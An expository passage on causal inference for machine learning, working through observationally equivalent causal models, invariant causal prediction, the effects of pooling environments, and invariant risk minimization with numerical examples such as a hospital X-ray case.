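Entangled labels would be a smaller problem if a large enough dataset from one environment revealed which signal was the cause. The running example shows that it need not. With a = 1, the chain C → Y → S starts from a C with variance 1, and Y and S each add noise with variance 1 to the variable before them. Now consider a model in which every arrow points the other way:

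S := noise with variance 3

Y := (2/3)·S + noise with variance 2/3

C := (1/2)·Y + noise with variance 1/2

All the noises are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. A joint normal distribution depends only on its means, variances and covariances, so it is enough to compare those. In the original model, the variances of C, Y and S are 1, 2 and 3. The covariance of C and Y is 1, that of Y and S is 2, and that of C and S is 1. In the reversed model, S has variance 3 by construction, and the other values are:

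Var(Y) = (4/9)·3 + 2/3 = 2

Cov(Y, S) = (2/3)·3 = 2

Var(C) = (1/4)·2 + 1/2 = 1

Cov(C, Y) = (1/2)·2 = 1

Cov(C, S) = (1/2)·2 = 1

They all match, so the two models have the same joint distribution. No statistical test on data from this environment can distinguish them, however large the sample. A third model, in which Y causes both C and S, also has this distribution. The three models differ only in their predictions about interventions. The table gives the average value of Y in each case.

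| | C → Y → S | S → Y → C | C ← Y → S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observes C = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Someone observes S = 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone sets C to 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone sets S to 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The difference matters even to someone who only wants predictions. The most accurate predictor in this environment is (C + S)/2 under all three models, but which signal stays reliable in other environments depends on which model is correct. If the original model is correct, C alone is the safe choice when the mechanism of S changes. If the reversed model is correct, the link from Y to C could change sign in a new environment, so that C := −(1/2)·Y + noise. Predicting Y by C would then give an error of 5, worse than the error of 2 from always guessing 0, while (2/3)·S would keep its original error of 2/3.

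### Pearl's ladder and the causal hierarchy theorem

The rows of the table belong to different levels of Pearl's (2018) hierarchy of causal questions, often called the ladder of causation. The two lower rungs, association and intervention, correspond to observing X and setting X, respectively. The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns what Y would have been in a particular case if X had been different, given what actually happened.

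*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the answers on each rung of the hierarchy are quite different. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

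The same chapter contains the causal hierarchy theorem, which generalises the problem with the reversed chain. For almost every structural causal model, there is another model with the same associations but different effects for some intervention, and another with the same effects for all interventions but a different result for some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

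Associations alone never determine the effects of interventions. If the variables in a model depend on one another, one can always construct a second model with the same associations in which a single hidden variable generates all the variables. In the second model, changing one of the original variables has no effect on the others. If the variables are all independent, one can instead add a causal effect that leaves the associations unchanged.

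Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactuals undecided. Suppose the survival rate is 50% with or without a treatment. In one model, the treatment makes no difference to anyone. In another, half the patients survive only if they receive it, and the other half survive only if they do not. A randomised trial would give the same result under both models. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway under the first model and would have lived without it under the second.

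Bareinboim and colleagues prove the theorem for variables with finitely many values, so it does not directly cover normal distributions. The calculation for C, Y and S does not depend on the theorem. They also give a yes-or-no version of the chain, in which the first variable is a coin toss and each later variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. Setting the first variable to "yes" makes the last one "yes" with probability 0.82. In the reversed chain, which has the same joint distribution, the same intervention leaves that probability at 0.5. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), which also considers infinite cases, the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones.

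Observational data can lack much of the information needed to answer questions about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of models of size n in which a fixed-length description can be enough to answer every question about associations, while answering the questions about interventions takes information that grows in proportion to n². This gap remains even with infinite observational data.

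The theorem concerns what follows from a distribution *without* further assumptions, but a learner may have correct assumptions built into it. A language model's training text also includes reports of experiments, so the model can learn the result of an intervention by reading about it. The theorem therefore does not establish Fokoué's claim, in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that any system that learns only from observational data, including nearly all current language models, is provably restricted to the lowest rung.

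### Assumptions that can break the tie

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that learning about the consequences of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations. One of the most natural is that causes come before their effects. If the hospital measured each patient's exposure before the illness began and recorded the score afterwards, neither the reversed model nor the model in which Y causes both C and S can be correct.

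Time order does not rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose a hidden variable H has variance 1, C equals H, and Y is H plus noise with variance 1. The score S depends on Y as before. This model has the same joint distribution and time order as the original, but setting C has no effect on Y. To exclude it, the analyst must also assume that C and Y have no common cause, which is the assumption of independent noise terms in the definition of a structural causal model.

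The shape of the noise can also reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose C and U each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. They still have mean 0 and variance 1, but Y = C + U can now only be −2, 0 or 2. In the causal direction, subtracting C from Y leaves U, which is independent of C. In the other direction, the best straight-line prediction of C from Y is Y/2, so the remainder is C − Y/2. This remainder is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. It depends on Y, so no reversed linear model with independent noise can fit the data. With normal noise, the remainder is independent of the predictor in both directions, which is why the reversed chain fitted so well.

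Non-normal noise distinguishes a model from its reverse only if the analyst also restricts the form of the equations. A nonlinear reversed model fits the same data perfectly. In that model, C has the same sign as Y when Y is not 0, and a coin toss decides C when Y is 0. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which allows rival models of any form.

Under weaker assumptions such as faithfulness, one can often discover fragments of the causal graph from observational data, as Bareinboim and colleagues note. In the running example, C and S are dependent overall but independent given Y. With faithfulness and no hidden common causes, this pattern implies that Y lies between C and S, but all three models in the table remain possible.

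These assumptions are hard to use with raw images. The scanner records all the pixels of an X-ray at nearly the same moment, so their order in time does not distinguish a shadow on the lung from a metal token. Tests based on the shape of the noise require a separate variable for each cause and effect, which the analyst does not yet have when the measurements are entangled.

### What pooling and shuffling discard

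Data from several environments can help distinguish the causal mechanism from the spurious signal, but pooled training discards the record of which environment each example came from. Suppose one hospital has a = 1, another has a = −1, and each supplies half the patients. An analyst with the hospital labels can see that the slope of the line predicting Y from S changes sign between the hospitals, while the slope for C stays the same.

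When the data are pooled without the labels, the slope for S is 0. A single hospital would produce the same data if its staff tossed a coin for each patient to decide which way round to use the scale, and in that hospital the relation between S and Y would be stable.

Training procedures usually shuffle the examples as well, which discards their order, and that order can make up for missing labels. If the first thousand records come from one hospital and the next thousand from the other, an analyst can find where the slope for S changes sign, even if nobody recorded the hospitals' names.

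Shuffling the data before splitting it into training and test sets also puts examples from every environment in both sets. If a reader of the chess books were tested this way on new puzzles, each puzzle would still have arrows or notes beside it, so a good score would not be evidence that the reader had learned chess.

Pooling and shuffling examples does no harm if they are all independent draws from one distribution. Researchers commonly assume this, but Parascandolo and colleagues argue that the assumption hides variety in the data. They give the example of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It has no environment labels, although each photograph comes from a different physical setting.

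Pooling environments can also create a new spurious signal. Parascandolo and colleagues constructed a dataset with two spurious features. When these features are plotted against each other, a vertical line separates the two classes in one environment and a horizontal line separates them in the other. When they pooled the environments, a diagonal line separated the classes in both and became the most natural rule. A learner trained on either environment alone would not have found that rule.

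Pooling removes the environment labels but leaves information about the environment in the inputs. A pneumonia network trained on pooled data can still use the hospital to make predictions, but an analyst without the labels can't compare hospitals to find out whether it does.

### Experiments that vary the strength of the spurious signal

Researchers have varied the strength of spurious signals to find out how much learners come to rely on them. Zech and colleagues selected five groups of 20,000 patients from their X-ray data, each with half its patients from each hospital system. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the split of cases between the two systems changed. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new patients from the same two systems and on the Indiana images.

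| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from its own hospital systems. As the difference in rates grew, the network did better on its own systems and worse in Indiana. The gap between the two tests is well established for all four unbalanced groups. The decline in the Indiana scores is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

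In the same study, the network trained on all the available data from both systems had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for a network trained on NIH images alone and 0.756 for one trained on Mount Sinai images alone. The margins of error overlap here too, so the result does not establish that pooling helped, but it complicates the case against pooling because the comparison shows no sign of harm. The pooled network's score on its own systems still greatly overstated how well it would do elsewhere.

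The strength of the association is only one of several factors. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) varied it along with the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. They generated points on a plane from two yes-or-no variables, A and B. In observational examples, A influences B, so features of B also help predict A. In interventional examples, they set B independently of A, so a network that relied on features of B to predict A would lose accuracy.

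The Circles dataset has four round clusters of points, one for each combination of A and B. When the clusters were far apart, a straight line was enough to predict A, and ordinary pooled training lost accuracy only when about 99% of the training examples were observational. Training with separate batches for observational and interventional examples prevented any loss of accuracy, even if only 1% of the examples were interventional.

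The Windmill dataset was harder. Both variables affect both coordinates of each point, so each coordinate mixes the two signals, and the boundary between the values of A is more complicated than the one for B. As Sreekumar and Boddeti made the boundary for A more complicated, networks of a given size relied more on B. Larger networks and networks trained on more interventional examples relied less on B.

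Size had the opposite effect when the researchers made the circles overlap so that no rule could predict A perfectly. Larger networks were more likely to rely on B, especially with few interventional examples. Larger networks therefore seem to help when the mechanism is complicated but learnable, and to do harm when the mechanism leaves errors that only the spurious signal can remove. All the networks were small and trained on artificial two-dimensional data, so it is unclear how far this pattern extends to larger systems.

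Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, trained networks on four sets of truck and bus images in which the proportion of trucks that were white rose from 0.75 to 0.9. They tested each network on data with the same colour bias and on the original test data, which they treated as unbiased. Between the weakest and the strongest bias, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased test, while average precision for trucks, a standard score for object detectors, fell by 21% on the unbiased one.

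Li and colleagues do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, and the two figures use different measures, so their sizes cannot be compared directly. They also acknowledge that the problem is difficult to quantify fully. But the directions of the changes agree with the X-ray results. An engineer who tested the networks only on images with the same colour bias would have concluded that the networks were improving as they relied more on colour.

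## How interventions and changing environments reveal the mechanism

An experiment is the most direct way to choose between causal models that fit the same data. For example, setting the exposure C would show whether C → Y → S is the correct model among the three that fit one hospital's data. This experiment would be unethical because it would expose people to a toxin, but comparing hospitals that already differ can sometimes answer the same question.

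Suppose patients at a second hospital have more varied exposures, so the variance of C is 4 instead of 1, and the staff at both hospitals use the scoring scale in the same way (a = 1). The slope for predicting Y from C is 1 at both hospitals, but the slope for predicting Y from S rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. If the illness develops in the same way at both hospitals, only the model C → Y → S is consistent with these figures. If S caused Y, the slope for S would be the same at both. If Y caused both C and S, nothing in the data would influence Y, so its variance would be 2 at both.

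Economists call such comparisons natural experiments. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, cite David Card and Alan Krueger's minimum wage study, which compared employment in New Jersey, where the minimum wage went up, with employment in Pennsylvania, where it did not.

### The argument from invariance to causes

The inference from invariance to causes has four premises:

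1. The target's mechanism is the same in every environment.
2. The environments change some of the other mechanisms.
3. The target and its recorded causes share no hidden cause.
4. The environments differ enough to rule out every set of predictors that leaves out a cause.

The first and third premises imply that the relation between the target and its direct causes is invariant, as Haavelmo understood in 1943. Bühlmann notes that researchers only recently considered the reverse, inferring causes from invariance, perhaps because large modern datasets make invariance much easier to check.

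The reverse inference is harder because some invariant signals, such as fever when every hospital has the same disease rate, are not causes. The environments must differ in ways that break these non-causal relations, which the second and fourth premises are meant to ensure.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this argument into a statistical method:

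1. List every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of the target given those predictors is the same in every environment. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the predictors that belong to every set that passed.

The set of true causes should be among the sets that pass, but the analyst does not know which one it is. The method takes the intersection because a predictor that belongs to every passing set must also belong to the true one.

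The running example has four sets to test. The table gives the best predictor of Y from each set, with its average squared error, at one hospital with a = 1 and two possible hospitals with a = 2. Since all the variables are normally distributed, a set passes if both its predictor and its error are the same in the environments being compared.

| Predictors | a = 1, Var(C) = 1 | a = 2, Var(C) = 1 | a = 2, Var(C) = 4 |
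|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 |
| C | C, error 1 | C, error 1 | C, error 1 |
| S | 0.67·S, error 0.67 | 0.44·S, error 0.22 | 0.48·S, error 0.24 |
| C and S | 0.5·C + 0.5·S, error 0.5 | 0.2·C + 0.4·S, error 0.2 | 0.2·C + 0.4·S, error 0.2 |

Suppose the analyst has data from the hospitals in the first two columns. The empty set and the set containing C both pass, but they share no predictors, so the method returns nothing. This is the right answer for these data, because a model in which Y causes both C and S would fit both hospitals equally well.

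If the second hospital is instead the one in the last column, the empty set fails because the variance of Y has changed. Only the set {C} passes, so the method returns C.

The method would also have returned C if the variance of C had changed and a had stayed at 1. The set containing both C and S would then pass too, but C is the only predictor it shares with the set containing C alone. The change in exposures therefore identifies the cause. As Peters and colleagues point out, intervening on an effect of the target can only rule that effect out as a cause.

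### The confidence guarantee

Let S* be the set of true causes, Ŝ the set the method returns, and α the highest probability that a test rejects a set that is in fact invariant. If the target's mechanism is constant and there are no hidden common causes, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every predictor the method returns is a true cause. If S* passes its test, the intersection contains only members of S*. The method can therefore return a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects S*, which happens with probability at most α. Only the test of S* matters, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of sets tested.

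The guarantee holds even when the environments are identical, in which case the empty set passes and the method returns nothing. However, a method that always returned nothing would satisfy the same guarantee, so the guarantee alone does not make the method useful.

Peters and colleagues tested their method, invariant causal prediction, on 100 kinds of simulated linear system, with 1,000 datasets for each. It kept the rate of false claims at or below 5%, while the rates for all the other methods reached 40% or more. But LiNGAM, a method that uses non-normal noise, was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in 54 of the 100 kinds of system, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction.

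They also applied the method to yeast, using measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes. One environment consisted of 160 normal samples, and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. The researchers held back a third of these strains at a time to check the predictions. A prediction that one gene affects another counted as correct if deleting the first moved the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. Of the method's eight predictions that they could check, six were correct. Random guessing would be correct 9.2% of the time, and none of the other methods got more than two of its top eight predictions right.

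This is encouraging, but eight predictions are very few. If 9.2% of gene pairs meet the criterion, the data contain hundreds of thousands of effects, although many may be indirect. The accuracy also depended on how well a model had to fit before the researchers accepted its predictions. With a looser requirement, the method made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. The researchers had introduced the requirement because they thought the data probably violated some of their assumptions, such as linearity and the absence of hidden causes.

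### Can one mechanism change alone?

The argument assumes that exposures or scoring habits can change while the illness develops as before. Philosophers call this modularity, and it is closely related to Haavelmo's autonomy. Nancy Cartwright argues that many systems lack it. One of her examples is a carburettor in which the shape of a single chamber helps determine how much fuel arrives by each of two routes. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change the flow through one route will also change the flow through the other. Such designs are common because making one part do several jobs saves space and material.

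Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, who defend modularity, reply that two mechanisms are distinct only if someone could, in principle, interfere with one without affecting the other. If that is impossible, a model that gives each relation its own equation misdescribes the system. They also understand an intervention as a change to a variable's value, and someone could in principle add fuel by one of the routes without reshaping the chamber.

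This reasonably describes what a correct causal model should look like, but it doesn't help an analyst identify which relations in a dataset are separate mechanisms. Two hospitals may differ in some underlying way, such as the kind of patients they admit, that affects both the course of the illness and how staff score it.

Invariant causal prediction requires the target's own equation to stay the same across the observed environments, but it does not require full modularity. The environments may change any number of the other mechanisms, together or separately, and even which of the other variables cause which. In Haavelmo's terms, the target's equation need not persist under every conceivable change.

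If the target's equation does change, the method often returns nothing. Suppose the second hospital has a = 2 and the toxin is twice as harmful to its patients, so that Y := 2C + U. All four sets then fail, which shows that a premise is false or a test made an error, since the set of true causes would otherwise have passed. It would be worse if the set of true causes failed and a wrong set passed by coincidence. Peters and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the method is still unlikely to return an effect of the target, although it may return an indirect cause.

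They also suggest a version of the test for cases where the target's mechanism may have changed in a few unknown environments. If the analyst can put an upper limit on the number of such environments, a set passes if it is invariant after leaving out at most that many.

Some later methods require less of the relation to stay the same. Peters and colleagues test whether the whole distribution of the target given its causes stays the same, while other researchers require only its average to be constant. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) requires the noise level to be constant. Suppose the course of the illness is less predictable at the second hospital, so that U has variance 2 instead of 1. The average of Y given C is still C, so C satisfies the condition on averages but fails the other two.

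### Causes that nobody recorded

A hidden cause can make a true causal relation look unstable, as the gene variant did in the drug example. Let H be a cause of Y that nobody recorded. In environment e, the distribution of Y given C is an average over the possible values of H:

Pₑ(Y given C) = Σₕ P(Y given C, H = h) · Pₑ(H = h given C)

The first factor in each term comes from the target's mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the probability of each value of H among people with a given exposure, and it can vary between environments. If it does, the relation between Y and C will usually vary too.

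For example, suppose poor housing (H) both increases exposure to the toxin and makes the illness worse:

C := H + N

Y := C + H + U

H, N and U are independent and normal with mean 0, and H and U have variance 1. Raising C by one unit always raises Y by one unit. But if N has variance 1, the slope of the line that predicts Y from C is 1.5, because people with high exposures tend to have poor housing. If N has variance 3 in another city, exposure predicts housing less well there, and the slope is 1.25. Because the slopes differ, the set containing C fails, even though C causes Y and its effect is the same in both cities.

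Peters and colleagues describe a way around this problem if the hidden variable has the same distribution everywhere and its influence is simply added to that of the recorded causes. The analyst looks for a coefficient γ such that Y − γC has the same distribution in every environment. In the housing example, the variance of this quantity is

(2 − γ)² + (1 − γ)²·Var(N) + 1.

It is the same for all values of Var(N) only if γ = 1, which is the true effect. But with several predictors, ordinary regression cannot find the coefficients, and the time a brute-force search takes grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

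Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider hidden causes whose own distribution may change. They argue that a spurious signal can then be worth using, because it may carry information about the cause that is missing from the data. In their main example, with the variables renamed, X is a recorded variable that does not influence Y:

Y := C + H + U

X := H − C + V

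C, H, U and V are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. H might be a patient's frailty, and X a blood test that responds to both frailty and exposure. Adding C to X gives H + V, a noisy measurement of the hidden cause H. In the original environment, the best predictor from C alone is C itself, with an error of 2. The best predictor from C and X is C + (C + X)/2, with an error of 1.5. The table gives each predictor's error when applied unchanged in a new environment.

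| Change in the new environment | Error using C alone | Error using C and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| C has extra noise | 2 | 1.5 |
| The mean of H rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| H has extra noise with variance 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| X has extra noise with variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

Dropping X helps only if the blood test becomes unreliable. If patients become frailer on average, the predictor that uses only the recorded cause does much worse than the one that includes the spurious signal. Invariant causal prediction finds no cause in this case, because frailty affects Y directly and cannot be fully determined from the recorded variables.

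Zuo and Wang therefore propose choosing the predictors separately for each environment. Their algorithm first fits one model for each candidate set of predictors, using all the training data. It then learns which model tends to work best in environments with particular features, such as a high variance of X. In a new environment, it calculates the same features from the predictors alone and uses them to choose a model.

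This can work only if changes that favour different models affect the distribution of the predictors differently, and they do not always do so. In both of the last two rows of the table, the variance of X rises from 3 to 7, and C and X have the same joint distribution. No rule based only on the predictors can therefore distinguish the two cases, although X is worth using in one and harmful in the other. The algorithm also needs some training environments in which X is unreliable to learn when to drop X.

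Zuo and Wang tested the algorithm on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each of 730 days as an environment and using four weather measurements as predictors. Its average squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all four. Invariant causal prediction found no causes and could only predict the overall average, which gave an error of 47.44. A model that adjusted every coefficient to the day's conditions had the lowest error, 30.37. In a second test, on incomes in 51 American states and territories, the differences between the main methods were small compared with the variation between groups of states. These results support adapting to the environment, but they don't establish that choosing a set of predictors is the best way to adapt.

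### How much the environments must differ

Peters and colleagues give several conditions under which their method finds all the causes, given enough data from a linear system with normal noise. One is that every predictor has an environment in which it alone is set, by an intervention, to a value other than its usual mean. Another requires only two environments, as long as the second changes the noise in all the predictors at once by random amounts. In some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough, barring an exact numerical coincidence.

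Interventions on every cause can still fail to reveal any of them. Suppose two causes, A and B, follow the equations

B := −A + noise

Y := A + B + noise

where A and the noise in B have the same distribution, with mean 0. One experiment sets A to 0 and another sets B to 0. The distribution of Y is the same in both experiments as it was without any intervention, so the empty set passes and the method returns nothing. Setting B to any value other than 0 would have changed the mean of Y and ruled out the empty set.

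An analyst with only one dataset can sometimes create environments by splitting it. Peters and colleagues did this with data on 4,739 American high-school pupils to find out what influenced whether pupils later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. Test scores and whether the father had a degree were the only predictors with a clear effect in all the sets that passed. There was no experiment to check this result against.

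The variable used for splitting must not be an effect of the target. Distance from a college qualifies because it was settled before the pupils finished their education. In the running example, splitting patients by their score S would be invalid because S is an effect of Y.

Merging environments does not invalidate the guarantee, but it can hide the differences that the method needs. According to *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024), an analyst who relies on invariance alone needs environments that differ, but one environment may be enough if the analyst also knows something about the form of the target's equation.

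### Two auxiliary environments

Montagna and Locatello prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to identify the whole causal graph, however many variables it contains. Some earlier results for nonlinear systems needed more environments as the number of variables grew.

Unlike invariant causal prediction, they assume that every mechanism is the same in all three environments and that the distribution of every noise term changes, including the target's. Invariant causal prediction would reject the true causes in such data because it requires the distribution of the target's noise to stay the same. Conversely, their theorem does not apply to hospitals that use the scoring scale differently, because a change in *a* is a change in a mechanism.

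The proof compares how the probability density changes from one environment to another. It can be illustrated with C and Y = C + U. In the base environment, C and U are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first auxiliary environment, C has variance 2 and U has mean 1. In the second, C has mean 1 and U has variance 2. The steps for Y are:

1. In each environment, take the logarithm of the joint density of C and Y, and calculate its rate of change as Y varies and C stays fixed.
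2. Subtract the result for each auxiliary environment from the result for the base. The differences are −1 for the first and −U/2 for the second.
3. Divide the first difference by the second, which gives 2/U.

This ratio depends only on U, so it is independent of C. Repeating the steps for C, with Y held fixed, gives (2 − C)/(U − 2). This ratio is not independent of Y; for instance, it always equals 1 when Y = 4. The analyst can therefore conclude that Y comes after C in the causal order.

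More generally, the mechanism is the same in every environment, so its contribution cancels in the division. For a variable that causes none of the others, the ratio depends only on that variable's own noise. The analyst can find such a variable, remove it, and repeat the process until all variables are in order.

The theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, selection or causal loops, and that the noise values can be recovered from the variables. It also assumes faithfulness and rules out certain coincidences in how the environments differ. Under similar assumptions, Montagna and Locatello prove that three environments are enough to answer counterfactual questions, which are on the top rung of Pearl's ladder. They caution that much of this depends on the absence of loops and hidden common causes.

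They tested the idea only on simulated data, with 3,000 observations per environment. On average, the estimated causal order contradicted about 10% of the arrows in graphs with three variables and about 30% in graphs with 20, which is much better than random ordering. They describe their algorithm more as a check on the theory than as a serious proposal for practical use, and the results do not establish that three real hospitals would be enough.

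### The cost of searching over predictors

Each additional predictor doubles the number of sets that invariant causal prediction may have to test. Ten predictors make 1,024 sets, and 20 make more than a million. Zuo and Wang left the method out of their income study because the data had 590 columns of predictors, which make 2⁵⁹⁰ possible sets, a number with 178 digits.

If the empty set passes, the search can stop because the intersection must be empty. Analysts can also shorten the search by limiting the size of the sets, or by first using ordinary regression on the pooled data to select promising predictors. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues selected ten candidates for each gene and tested sets of up to three, which reduced the search to 176 sets per gene. But screening predictors by regression can cause errors if it discards a true cause. Bühlmann notes that this screening is valid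 under faithfulness, and that in the worst case any algorithm for the method must go through all the sets.

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, reduce the search by checking, for each predictor, whether any invariant set leaves it out. They score each set by how much its regression coefficients and prediction error vary between environments. If the lowest score among the sets without a given predictor is too high, that predictor must be a cause. In the running example, the only sets without C are the empty set and the set containing S alone. Neither is invariant when a changes from 1 to 2 and the variance of C changes from 1 to 4, so C is a cause. The set containing C alone is invariant and leaves out S, so the method does not determine whether S is a cause.

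Their algorithm can discard whole groups of sets once it shows that none of them could have the best score. If it stops early, it can still bound how far its answer is from the best one. They also report that their test detects more causes than invariant causal prediction, partly because the older method's test on prediction errors can miss changes in the coefficients. For instance, suppose two equally large hospitals have a = 1 and a = −1. Pooling their data cancels the opposite slopes for S. If a test fits one line to the pooled data and compares the errors, they would have a variance of 2 at both hospitals, so the test would not reject S.

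*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) presents a Bayesian method that avoids testing the sets one by one. The method assigns each predictor one of two roles. An invariant predictor helps to produce the target and has one coefficient for all environments. A spurious predictor is modelled as a response to the target and has a separate coefficient in each environment. In the running example, C would have a single coefficient of 1, while S would have coefficients of 1 and 2 in the two environments. The method samples different assignments of roles and estimates the probability of each.

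Their conditions for identifying the roles include a version of the worked example's requirement that leaving out any cause must make the mean or variance of what remains differ between environments. To keep the calculations manageable, the method also assumes that spurious predictors are independent of the invariant ones once the target is known. This is true of the score S, but not of the blood test X, which responds directly to exposure. The researchers prove that the method can still identify the right predictors when this assumption is false, but only under certain conditions.

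All of these search methods assume that each possible cause has its own column. If the only columns are M₁ = C + S and M₂ = C − S, and a and the variance of C both change as before, none of the four possible sets of columns is invariant. The method returns nothing, even though (M₁ + M₂)/2 equals C. When measurements mix several variables, as the pixels of an image do, a learner has to construct the invariant feature before testing it. Methods such as invariant risk minimization aim to do this.

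## Learning invariant features from raw data

Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray resemble each other because they depend on the same lungs, body position and scanner, not because one pixel causes another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that causation in images happens between the real-world things the camera captures, so it makes little sense to look for a causal graph of the pixels. Text has the same problem, because no single word of a film review is the reviewer's opinion.

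The learner therefore needs a representation, which is a function that turns the raw input into one or more features. For the mixed columns M₁ and M₂, the representation (M₁ + M₂)/2 recovers the exposure C.

Arjovsky and colleagues use photographs of cows and camels to explain how different environments can help a learner find invariant features. Suppose cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. Green predicts "cow" in both countries, but the strength of the link varies. The animal's shape identifies a cow equally well in both, so comparing the countries gives a reason to keep the shape and discard the background.

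### One predictor for every environment

Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation Φ on which one predictor w is optimal in every environment. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the problem is to minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

over Φ and w, on the condition that no other predictor applied to Φ would have a lower loss than w in any of the environments. The notation w ∘ Φ means that w takes the output of Φ as its input. The sum rewards accuracy, and the condition excludes features whose relation with the target changes. For squared error, the condition holds if examples with the same feature value have the same average Y in every environment. The noise in Y may vary, which invariant causal prediction does not allow.

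Checking the condition directly would require a separate optimisation in every environment for each candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that a neural network can minimise by ordinary gradient descent:

1. Let Φ produce a single number, and let w be a number that multiplies it.
2. Fix w at 1. Doubling the feature and halving w leaves the prediction unchanged, so one value of w is as good as another. Φ is now the whole predictor.
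3. In each environment, calculate how fast the loss would change if w moved slightly away from 1. For squared error, this rate is zero only if 1 is the best multiplier.
4. Square the rate, multiply it by a constant λ, and add it to the loss.

For squared error, the loss with multiplier w is

Rₑ(wΦ) = w²·E[Φ²] − 2w·E[ΦY] + E[Y²],

where E stands for an average over environment e. Its derivative at w = 1 is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), so the penalty is

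Dₑ(Φ) = 4(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY])².

The practical objective is the sum of Rₑ(Φ) + λ·Dₑ(Φ) over the environments. With λ = 0, it reduces to pooled training.

Arjovsky and colleagues penalise the derivative rather than the distance between w and the best predictor in each environment, because the derivative penalty changes smoothly and the distance can jump. In the running example with a = 1, suppose the representation consists of C and c·S for some number c, and w gives them weights of 1 and 0. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5/c, so the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25/c². It is about 25 at c = 0.1 and 2,500 at c = 0.01, but at c = 0 the representation contains only C and the distance should be 0. Gradient descent on the distance would therefore increase c, moving away from the right answer of c = 0.

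### The penalty in the running example

Suppose the first hospital has a = 1 and Var(C) = 1, and the second has a = 2 and Var(C) = 4. For the feature C, E[Φ²] and E[ΦY] both equal Var(C), so the penalty is zero at both hospitals.

The feature (C + S)/2 was the best predictor at the first hospital, so its penalty there is also zero. At the second hospital, it equals 1.5·C + U + 0.5·V, so E[Φ²] = 10.25, E[ΦY] = 7, and the penalty is 4 × 3.25² = 42.25. The best multiplier there is 7/10.25, or about 0.68, so the feature's values are too large for the second hospital. The table adds two more features, including the predictor that pooled training selects when the hospitals have equal weight.

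| Feature | Error, first hospital | Error, second hospital | Penalty, first hospital | Penalty, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (C + S)/2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 | 42.25 |
| 0.31·C + 0.38·S (pooled training) | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| −0.44·C + 0.62·S | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled predictor has a total error of 0.85 and a total penalty of 0.73, while C has a total error of 2 and no penalty. The objective therefore favours C over the pooled predictor only if λ is above about 1.6.

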